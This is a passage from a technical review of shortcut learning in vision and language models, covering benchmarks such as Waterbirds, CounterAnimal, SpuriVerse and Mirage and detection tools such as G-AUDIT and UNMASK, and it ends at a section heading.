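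The researchers solved this by changing the images that the transformer had to classify during training. The labeled examples still contained the shortcut, but the images to classify came equally from all four groups, so the background was misleading for half of them. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 512 examples. They also trained ordinary classifiers on the same examples for comparison.

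| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, shuffling only | 92.6% | 77.5% | 26.0% | 87.5% |
| Transformer, shuffling and balanced test images or sentences | 92.0% | 90.2% | 68.5% | 87.7% |
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 88.5% | 75.7% | 49.9% | 87.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.1% | 86.9% | 61.5% | 87.2% |

Balancing made a large difference on Waterbirds-severe and CelebA. On MultiNLI, where the shortcut was a negation word, all four methods were within half a point of each other, so this test provides little evidence about how to deal with trigger words.

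The improved transformer had learned to ignore one particular background signal, which is less useful than learning to recognize shortcuts. After training on ordinary Waterbirds, it classified every common case in Waterbirds-severe correctly and every exception incorrectly. When the labels in the prompt described the background instead of the bird, its overall accuracy was 54.4%. The examples in the prompt showed it a new task, but they could not override what it had learned in training.

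These transformers are much smaller than commercial language models, and they had no other task. More recently, *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) tested language models by adding irrelevant numbers to the worked examples in a prompt while keeping the solutions correct. On the harder of two sets of mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2% when every example contained such numbers. The versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters did not get worse. The numbers were a distraction rather than a shortcut, because they did not predict the answer, but the result shows that checking the solutions in a prompt's examples is not enough.

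### Instructions, examples and voting

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that some of the material may be irrelevant. When Shi and colleagues added the sentence "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions," Codex's accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the 22.6 points it had lost. Putting an irrelevant sentence in the worked example instead raised accuracy to 76.8%, and doing both raised it to 78.1%.

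Taking the most common of 20 answers raised accuracy to 88.1%. The errors varied from one attempt to the next, and at least one of the 20 answers was right for 99.7% of the problems. But the model solved every altered version of only 30% of the original problems.

Later results are less favorable to prompting. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models still struggled with GSM-NoOp after seeing several examples with similar irrelevant information. Lee, Jo and colleagues found that prompting changed the average score of Qwen3-4B by between −6% and +2%.

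Worked examples may be more useful against a misleading hint. Fu and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that they thought a particular wrong answer was correct. Across six tasks, the resulting loss of accuracy averaged 16.2% of the maximum possible loss when the prompt had no examples, 5.7% when it had four, and 10.0% when it had eight.

### Filtering the prompt

Another approach is to remove irrelevant material before the model answers. In System 2 Attention, which Jason Weston and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar proposed in 2023, a language model first rewrites the prompt to leave out irrelevant or biased material, then answers from the rewritten version.

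The filter processes the same distracting text, so the text may mislead it too. It can also delete necessary facts. On Shi and colleagues' problems, a filter that always removed the useless sentence would restore accuracy to 95.0%. If it also deleted a necessary fact from 24% of the problems, making them unsolvable, the whole gain would disappear. On problems with no useless sentence, filtering could only lower accuracy.

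A milder method is to have the model list the smaller questions it must answer, which directs it to the relevant facts without deleting the others. Shi and colleagues tested this as least-to-most prompting, which solved 77.5% of the altered problems, and 93.4% when combined with voting over 20 answers. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) describes a related method, chain-of-defensive-thought, which encourages the model to check its references explicitly. Lee, Jo and colleagues are pessimistic about this family of methods and report that "context engineering", or controlling what information enters the prompt, did not make models robust.

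### Training on distracting contexts

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that training on synthetic mathematics problems with strong distractors improved performance on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problems. Lee, Jo and colleagues got mixed results when they trained Qwen3-4B on questions with distractors and tested it on their 11 datasets. The table gives harmonic means.

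| Treatment | Unrelated document | Unrelated conversation | Look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 34.8 | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.2 | 21.7 | 16.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the answer | 38.1 | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, additional reward for finding the relevant information | 44.6 | 40.8 | 33.4 |

The paper gives the harmonic mean of the 11 scores it lists as 55.5, but the correct value is 44.6. The printed figure is higher than even the ordinary average of those scores.

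Supervised fine-tuning made the model much worse, which Lee, Jo and colleagues attribute to the model losing abilities it already had. Rewarding correct answers helped, in line with Fu and colleagues' results. The additional reward resembles a rationale because it indicates which part of the prompt deserves credit. It raised all three averages, but the model's score on AIME problems with look-alike text was lower with it (25.5%) than without it (27.2%).

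Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to teach a transformer about shortcuts in general by varying them. They created classification tasks from 191 categories of nature photographs. In each task, they copied part of the embeddings of one class into a few members of the other, so the shortcut was a different set of numbers each time. They also gave the transformer a label showing which examples were exceptions.

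On Waterbirds, which it had not been trained on, this transformer reached 92.2% worst-group accuracy with 256 examples, compared with 88.1% for ordinary training and 89.8% for Group DRO. On Waterbirds-severe it reached only 2.3%, while ordinary training reached 65.4% and Group DRO 78.6%. It performed well until the added background signal was about 40% as strong as the average embedding. Varied training therefore protected the transformer against new shortcuts roughly as strong as those it was trained on, but made it less accurate than an ordinarily trained model when the shortcut was much stronger.

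### When extra material helps

Text on a related topic can help a model even if it does not contain the answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and the model's top responses included "love" and "football". When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the primary language in Russia is Russian, the top responses shifted to words such as "Spanish". Unrelated or random text slightly lowered the correct answer's score in most of the models tested.

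This seems to conflict with Shi and colleagues' finding that sentences on the same topic do the most harm. The likely explanation is that the sentence about Russia clarified what kind of answer the question called for, while the sentence about Maria's neighbor gave the model a second number of months to use in a calculation that already had the right one. Look-alike documents do harm in the same way, by giving the model an alternative to the real evidence.

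For labeled examples, the number of exceptions to the shortcut matters most. On Waterbirds-severe, a classifier trained ordinarily on 16 examples had a worst-group accuracy of 1.9%, because the set was too small to include any exceptions. With 512 examples, about 50 of which were exceptions, it reached 75.7%. The transformer trained on balanced images reached 61.9% with only four examples, but it had already learned from other Waterbirds-severe images which signal to ignore.

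## Whether recent large models still rely on shortcuts

Much of the evidence on images comes from networks trained on a few thousand photographs with one strong shortcut. Large models trained on data from across the web might behave differently. Even if most web pictures of ducks show water, a collection of billions of images includes many ducks on grass. According to Marty and colleagues' theory, a complicated rule that is always right beats a simple rule with exceptions, given enough examples. Web data also come from many sources, so a shortcut that works in one may fail in another.

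### The evidence in favor of scale

CLIP's results on unusual images support this view. ResNet-101, a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, scored 77.2% on ordinary ImageNet test images but 27.6% on drawings of the same classes, according to *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). The version of CLIP in An and colleagues' tests scored 66.7% on the ordinary images and 46.2% on the drawings, so its accuracy fell much less.

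CLIP might have done well because its training data included near copies of the test drawings. The 2023 paper tested this by training CLIP on web images after removing those that most resembled the test images. Of the six test sets, drawings had the largest drop in accuracy, at 11% of the previous value. Near copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

*From What to How* (2025) tested whether CLIP could tell real members of a class from images that contained only something associated with the class. CLIP did better than simple classifiers trained for the task, and larger versions consistently did better than smaller ones. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that CLIP also handled an unfamiliar image style better when its training data covered more styles. But even with the most varied data, it did worse than a model that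 had seen similar examples.

### Animals in unusual places

These tests mostly used images chosen to expose the weaknesses of ImageNet models. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test for CLIP's own weaknesses. They collected animal photographs from the nature website iNaturalist, labeled the backgrounds by hand, and looked for animals that one version of CLIP recognized much better against some backgrounds than others. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 photographs against favorable backgrounds and 5,926 against unfavorable ones. That version of CLIP recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. It recognized 87.8% of vultures in the sky and 41.8% in trees.

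Wang and colleagues then tested other versions of CLIP. The last column below, calculated from their results, is the error rate in unfavorable settings divided by the rate in favorable ones.

| Version of CLIP | Training data | Favorable background | Unfavorable background | Gap | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points | 1.9 |
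| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 points | 2.1 |

Larger networks had smaller gaps, but more data alone helped little. For ViT-L/14, the gap was 17.6 points with 400 million LAION images, 16.0 with 2 billion, and 9.4 with the more carefully filtered DataComp-1B. Similarly, the earlier *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs, was more sensitive to backgrounds on Waterbirds than a modified version trained on about 12 million.

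Scale looks less helpful when error rates are compared as ratios. Better models made fewer errors in both settings, but an unfavorable background still nearly doubled the error rate. Using the larger model would greatly reduce the total number of errors but do little to make reliability more equal across settings.

The photographs in unfavorable settings could be harder to classify. Models trained on ImageNet had smaller accuracy gaps on them, which is evidence against this explanation, but the comparison favors those models because Wang and colleagues chose the photographs based on where CLIP failed. They also tested MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, two models that answer questions about images. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their CounterAnimal results are best treated as evidence about older models.

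Switching models may not help with a particular class either. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models and found that they tended to depend on spurious features for the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.

### SpuriVerse: shortcuts collected from a model's errors

Tests such as Waterbirds start with a shortcut that researchers chose, but Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started with a model's mistakes. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing collections, and it got 11,225 wrong. They then used GPT-4o to select 1,717 errors that might be due to spurious correlations and to suggest what had misled it. Two team members reviewed these cases and accepted 194. In one kind of case, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunlight and the model answers that it is raining.

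The researchers checked each accepted case with new images. GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without, and an image generator made ten pictures of each. They kept a case if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max). This left 124 types of spurious correlation. Each type includes its original image and the ten generated images with the misleading feature, for a total of 1,364 questions.

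The threshold is somewhat lenient. If the feature had no effect and a model was right half the time, it would still get at least three fewer images right on the ten with the feature than on the ten without it 13% of the time. Some of the categories also stretch the term "spurious correlation". About a third of the cases involve objects that often appear together, such as ski poles and skiing. In a slightly larger group, the model overlooks something because another part of the image is more prominent. In a few, it confuses things that look alike, such as when it mistakes a mannequin for a person.

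The table gives accuracy for all 15 models. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same four collections.

| Model | Original images | Generated images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
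| Llama 3.2 90B | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 29.8% | 31.7% | 72.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23.4% | 34.4% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.8% | 23.4% | 73.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.0% | 24.6% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 15.3% | 31.5% | 72.6% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

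Every model did worse than guessing on the original images, partly because the researchers chose questions that GPT-4o had already answered wrongly, and models often make the same mistakes. The generated images give a fairer comparison, especially for models that the researchers did not use to select the cases. Two of those models, o3 and o4-mini, did best, but they still scored 30 to 35 points lower than on ordinary questions.

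Model size had no consistent effect. GPT-4o scored twice as high as GPT-4o mini on the generated images, but Llama 3.2 did worse with 90 billion parameters than with 11 billion. *Causal-HalBench* (2025), which tests whether models report objects that are not in an image, found that newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL could be more susceptible to spurious correlations than older ones. It attributes this to larger training sets, but the models also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

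SpuriVerse does not show how often shortcuts cause errors in ordinary use, since its 124 cases came from more than 55,000 questions. The newest models it evaluates are from the first half of 2025, and nobody appears to have published scores for newer ones.

### Is a general warning enough?

Yang, Lee and colleagues tested two prompts that required no knowledge of the particular shortcut. In one, they asked the model to think step by step. In the other, they warned it that the image might contain spurious features associated with some of the answers, and told it to describe those features and then answer without using them.

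| Model | Prompt | Original images | Generated images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct question | 16.1% | 42.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 25.0% | 48.4% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | Warning | 41.9% | 58.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Direct question | 35.5% | 29.8% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Step by step | 33.1% | 38.2% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Warning | 50.0% | 52.5% | 69.4% |
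| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Direct question | 37.9% | 41.8% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Step by step | 37.9% | 48.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Warning | 51.6% | 56.9% | 72.2% |

The warning helped all three models and changed their accuracy on ordinary questions by less than two points. It closed about half of the gap between the generated images and ordinary questions. Step-by-step reasoning closed less of the gap, so the warning's benefit probably came partly from its content and not just from the longer answer.

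Any change of prompt would be expected to produce some of GPT-4o's gain on the original images, because the researchers chose questions it had answered wrong under the first prompt. This does not apply to Llama or Qwen. The size of Llama's improvement is uncertain, however, because with a direct question it scored 29.8% on the generated images here but 42.6% in the main test.

The researchers conclude that prompting is unlikely to be a general solution. The results support that conclusion, but they also suggest that the warning is worth including when a model may be given misleading images. The warning adds only three sentences to the prompt and does not require the user to know what the shortcut is.

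### Training on other shortcuts

Yang, Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on some types of spurious correlation and tested them on types left out of training. They repeated this with five different splits of the data. The table shows accuracy on the original images of the unseen types and on ordinary questions.

| Training data | Llama, unseen shortcuts | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen shortcuts | Qwen, ordinary questions |
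|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original images with shortcuts | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with shortcuts | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on generated images roughly doubled accuracy on shortcuts the models had not been trained on. Training on ordinary questions had little effect, so practice with the question format can't explain the improvement. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* also improved models through further training, but targeted particular surroundings.

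The training also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that some of the models' earlier accuracy on these questions had come from shortcuts. The training may instead have taught a new shortcut. Every training image contained something that pointed toward a wrong answer, so a model could improve by avoiding the most obvious option. This would raise accuracy on new misleading images but lower it on ordinary ones, where the obvious answer is usually right.

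The models did not reject their first choice every time, because Qwen would then have scored below 20% on ordinary questions instead of 67.2%. But a weaker tendency to do so would fit the results. Testing the fine-tuned models on the matching images without the misleading feature would help settle this, because models that had learned to examine the whole scene should do well on those images too.

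### Answers about images that are not there

Vision-language models can also rely on the wording of a question instead of the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested this by asking models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. The questions covered 20 categories and included "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" On average, the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described a nonexistent image, or "mirage", more than 60% of the time.

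Models were more likely to describe images they had not received, called mirages, when instructed to base statements "on the visual evidence in the data". With this instruction, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction specified the right kind of evidence but also implied that it was present. A developer who tells a model to rely on the image therefore needs a separate check that the model has received it.

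Asadi and colleagues also gave models existing tests with the images removed. They report that the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. To make a stricter test, they then removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without its image. The table gives accuracy before and after this step. MicroVQA covers microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine, and MMMU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

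| Test | Model | No images | With images | With images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
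| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

The 70% to 80% of accuracy that models reportedly keep without images includes correct guesses, and guessing alone would produce about 20% accuracy on five-option questions. Gemini 3 Pro also kept less than this range on two tests, with only 47% on MicroVQA and 49% on MedXpertQA-MM, according to the paper's counts. Compared with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, it did worse without images and better with them on all three tests, as one would expect if newer models used images more. However, on the 200 questions without images, some newer models described mirages more often than their predecessors did.

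On MMMU-Pro, the models still answered most of the remaining questions correctly, so they must have been using the images. On MicroVQA, all three scored close to chance on the remaining questions. They may often have kept an answer suggested by the wording even when the image contradicted it, although these questions are probably also harder. Luck also explains some of the removals, since three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate 49% of the questions.

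GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three tests when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Asadi and colleagues think the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if an image were present, but they acknowledge they have not identified the mechanism.

They also fine-tuned a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions without the images. On held-out questions from the same collection, it outperformed the large models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, though neither the large models nor the radiologists had practiced on 100,000 questions from the collection. Like Román Jaimes's test with hypotheses alone, this shows that the questions contain shortcuts, but not that the other models used them.

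The practical danger is that a model could diagnose an image that failed to upload. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent scans, skin photographs and heart recordings, with a prompt that falsely stated that one image was attached, as a faulty system might. Its answers included melanoma and heart attacks that would need immediate treatment. Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* (2026) reported that the study covered 12 models and had not yet gone through peer review. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

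### Traces of the camera

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image processing leave in pixels. These traces can correlate with what an image shows. In a large web collection, for example, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

Vision encoders are networks that turn images into lists of numbers for other models to use. To test whether they become sensitive to fine pixel traces that correlate with image classes, the researchers trained ResNet-50 on versions of ImageNet in which each class tended to have its own JPEG compression setting. As the correlation grew stronger, the network encoded more information about compression and became worse at classifying the original images. It also encoded more about resizing and the make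 of the camera, although the researchers had not linked either to the classes, so it had apparently become more sensitive to fine pixel traces in general.

A similar effect appeared with natural camera data. CLIP-style models were trained on three sets of 6.4 million web images with weak, ordinary or strong correlations between camera settings and subject matter. The stronger the correlation, the more a difference in cameras interfered with matching images by subject.

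Outlining the object would not remove such a shortcut, because the traces run through the object too. A user also could not describe the traces in a prompt without knowing they were there. Stojnić and colleagues instead changed the training images by blurring them, altering their colors or converting them to grayscale. This made ResNet-50 less sensitive to the traces and raised its accuracy on ImageNet drawings from 26.4% to 30.0%. The changes may also have helped in other ways, such as making the network rely less on color.

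Adding a layer trained to hide the compression setting while preserving other information made already trained encoders less sensitive to other traces as well. It often improved accuracy on unusual images, particularly for the most sensitive encoders, but sometimes lowered it for less sensitive ones such as DINOv2. Removing the traces also takes away information that helps encoders recognize AI-generated images.

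The already trained encoders in the study, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, are older than the study itself. The results also don't show how much the traces affect the answers of a large vision-language model built on such an encoder.

### Tools called for the wrong reason

Large models increasingly act as agents that can search the web or run code before answering, so a shortcut can affect what a model does without changing its answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, where web search was useful, and 500 mathematics problems, where running code was useful. They added an irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a label resembling a web index entry. They then put the same cue on mathematics problems.

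On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the trained agent searched the web in 0.9% of cases without the label and 40.1% with it. Its accuracy hardly changed (84.4% without the label, 83.0% with it), so checking only its final answers would not have revealed the problem. Another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, raised the search rate by 9.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%.

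Adding code-like cues to the mathematics problems in training did not have a comparable effect. The agent had improved greatly on factual questions but hardly at all on mathematics, and the researchers think it can form such a shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well. If so, more capable agents could be more vulnerable, but the evidence for this explanation comes from only two tools and one model. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since code-like cues on the factual questions increased searches by at most 3.5 points.

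The effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. The formatting cue increased searches on harder mathematics problems by 21.7 points when it appeared only with factual questions in training. The increase was 11.7 points when 80% of the training examples with the cue were factual, and zero when 70% were. The researchers suggest there may be a threshold, but they ran each condition only once, so its location is uncertain.

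To discourage unnecessary searches, they changed the reward:

total reward = *r* − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary tool calls),

where *r* is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each call was necessary. A correct answer with one unnecessary search therefore earned 0.5 instead of 1, and a correct answer with two earned nothing.

With this reward, none of the three search-related cues increased searches by more than 0.3 points, and overall accuracy on mathematics did not fall. The judge needed information only about what each question required, not about the cues. However, the reported results with this reward cover only mathematics problems, on which an agent that had stopped searching would do just as well. A test on factual questions would show whether the agent still searched when it needed to. The experiments also used a single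 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, so they show that this kind of shortcut can form but not how common it is in today's larger agents.

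## What can be done when nobody knows the shortcut

Most of the methods described so far need somebody to name the shortcut, mark the evidence or describe the setting. MARLA and GRASP can correct a model without that information, but neither identifies the shortcut for the developer. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the search for shortcuts. Their tools examine a dataset's records, the wording of its texts, the images a model ranks highest, or the parts of an image that affect a prediction. Each tool produces a list of possible shortcuts that a person still has to judge.

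### Searching a dataset's records

Medical datasets often record facts about each image, such as the patient's age or the year of the scan. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, a 2025 preprint by Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, introduced G-AUDIT, which researchers can use before training a diagnostic model to check whether any of these attributes could become a shortcut. Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration collaborated on the study, which has since appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*.

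G-AUDIT gives each attribute two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*),

where *H* is uncertainty, *Y* is the label and *A* is the attribute. An adjustment makes attributes with different numbers of categories comparable. If two classes are equally common, a yes-or-no attribute that matches the label 95% of the time, as the background does in Waterbirds, has a utility of 0.71. One that matches it 63% of the time has a utility of 0.05.

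Detectability measures how well a network can work out the attribute from the image. Both scores matter, because a model that receives only the image can't exploit the year unless the image contains traces of it. Drenkow and colleagues train a network to predict the attribute and test it on images it wasn't trained on. For skin lesions, they train separate networks on the malignant and the benign images, since a single network might guess the attribute by recognizing the disease.

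They applied this to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images, after leaving out images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The most suspicious attributes, such as image size, have nothing to do with the patient. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that an image's size can indicate which camera or clinic it came from. They had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions before the test, but traces of the original size remained.

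A utility of 0.05 is small, so the researchers also estimated how much damage such a shortcut could do. They added an artificial mark to the images, varied how often it agreed with the label, and tested the models on images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. When the mark's utility matched that of the real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and a new clinic would probably weaken a shortcut's link with the label rather than reverse it.

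Nobody knows which attributes of ISIC 2019 mislead models, so nobody can calculate how often the method's finds are right. In *Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, researchers planted artifacts in skin-lesion images so that they knew the right answer in advance. On real data, an expert has to interpret the scores. Age, for example, is a risk factor for skin cancer, so a model that uses it may not be relying on a shortcut. In a set of 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements, such as an unrecorded temperature. Whether a missing temperature is a shortcut depends on why the staff didn't take it.

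G-AUDIT is also limited to attributes that somebody has recorded. It could not have tested for the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs until the radiologist noticed the drains and recorded them, although Drenkow and colleagues claim that it would automatically help detect shortcuts like this one.

### Proposing and testing cues in text

A language model can propose attributes that no one has recorded. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used one to look for shortcuts in text classifiers. They showed GPT-4o batches of training examples without labels and asked for surface patterns that were not logically necessary for the task. GPT-4o had to write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. One line checks whether the hypothesis contains a word like "never", "no" or "not".

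GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns for the sentence pairs in MultiNLI. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. A program checked which patterns were associated with a label in 5,000 training examples, confirmed the associations on a separate part of those examples, and kept the ten highest-scoring patterns. Among these, many shared words were associated with "entailment" (the premise implies the hypothesis), negation with "contradiction", and a hypothesis much longer than the premise with "neutral".

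A pattern can predict the label without influencing the model, so UNMASK next looks at examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. Suppose 400 pairs have a negation word in the hypothesis but are not contradictions, and the model wrongly calls 60 of them contradictions (15%). Among 2,000 other pairs that are not contradictions and have no negation word, it makes this mistake 140 times (7%). Overall, the mistake occurs in 200 of 2,400 pairs, or 8.3%. A two-proportion test divides the difference between the rates by the variation expected from chance:

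*z* = (0.15 − 0.07) / √[0.083 × 0.917 × (1/400 + 1/2,000)] = 5.3.

UNMASK requires a *p*-value below 0.01, which corresponds to a *z* above 2.33, so negation passes easily. With a tenth as many examples and the same percentages, *z* would be only 1.7 and negation would fail.

Passing this test does not prove that the negation word causes the mistakes, because sentences with negation might be harder for other reasons. The test was also a weak filter, since all ten patterns passed it for both models that Ravuru and Srivastava studied, BERT and RoBERTa.

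The last step is an intervention in which GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, for instance by replacing "nobody is indoors" with "everyone is outdoors". A program confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the label. UNMASK counts the classifier as relying on the pattern if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. Nine of the ten patterns met this standard for BERT and six did for RoBERTa.

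The pattern that failed for both models was "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Of the ten patterns, it had the strongest association with its label, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as evidence that a strong correlation need not lead to reliance. Their evidence is thin, because the test used only 27 examples and they estimate that it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. BERT may well rely on this pattern too, since the average drop in probability was 7.4 points, almost as large as the 7.9 for negation words.

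As with G-AUDIT, the rate of true finds is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the real shortcuts. UNMASK did rediscover the two that earlier researchers had documented best, shared words and negation. A human reviewer checked 100 of the rewritten examples and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 had lost the pattern. However, patterns that occurred in the same example were usually removed together, so the measured drop may overstate the effect of each pattern.

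### When the proposed cues are wrong

A language model can propose a cue that is not a shortcut. For movie reviews, GPT-4o's proposals included words such as "excellent" and "terrible", which passed the statistical checks because they predict whether a review is positive. But these words express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. UNMASK's rewriting step rejected all 13 of the patterns it could test on two review datasets, because the classifier's answer hardly changed when a review was reworded to express the same opinion.

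Ravuru and Srivastava then tried correcting a classifier for eight of these patterns anyway. Balancing the data by the patterns and retraining the last layer barely changed accuracy on the original kind of review (92.1% before, 91.9% after), but lowered it on tweets from 79.0% to 75.3%. Erasing the patterns from the model's internal features reduced accuracy to 72.2% on the reviews and 62.8% on the tweets. These figures come from one training run, but the drop from erasing the patterns is too large to attribute to chance. A developer who erases a pattern that was wrongly proposed as a shortcut can therefore do serious harm to the classifier.

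Proposals worked better for CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that models classify as toxic or not. The table shows BERT's worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining with groups from different sources.

| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% |
| Language model's proposals, not tested | 65.1% |
| Individual words most associated with a label, statistically tested | 68.2% |
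| UNMASK | 71.8% |
| Human labels, from earlier research | 70.1% |

Even untested proposals helped on average, although their results varied by about four points between runs. UNMASK matched the human labels without information about which demographic groups the comments mentioned. Its ten patterns covered six of the eight labeled identities, missing only "male" and "female". This is good evidence that automatic proposals can replace expensive group labels when the shortcut consists of recognizable words.

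But UNMASK's list also included insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing them had the largest effect of any pattern, lowering the probability of "toxic" by about 67 points. Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so a person still has to decide whether a classifier should rely on a word after the rewriting step has shown that it does.

An unsuitable proposal may matter less when the developer uses it only to describe an image. For example, GPT-4 suggested "fortress" as an attribute for satellite photographs, but PerceptionCLIP gives little weight to descriptions that match an image poorly. A missing proposal is harder to deal with. UNMASK can't find shortcuts that involve a text's topic or general style, because no simple rule about words or length can describe them.

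### Comparing a model's favorite images with the rest

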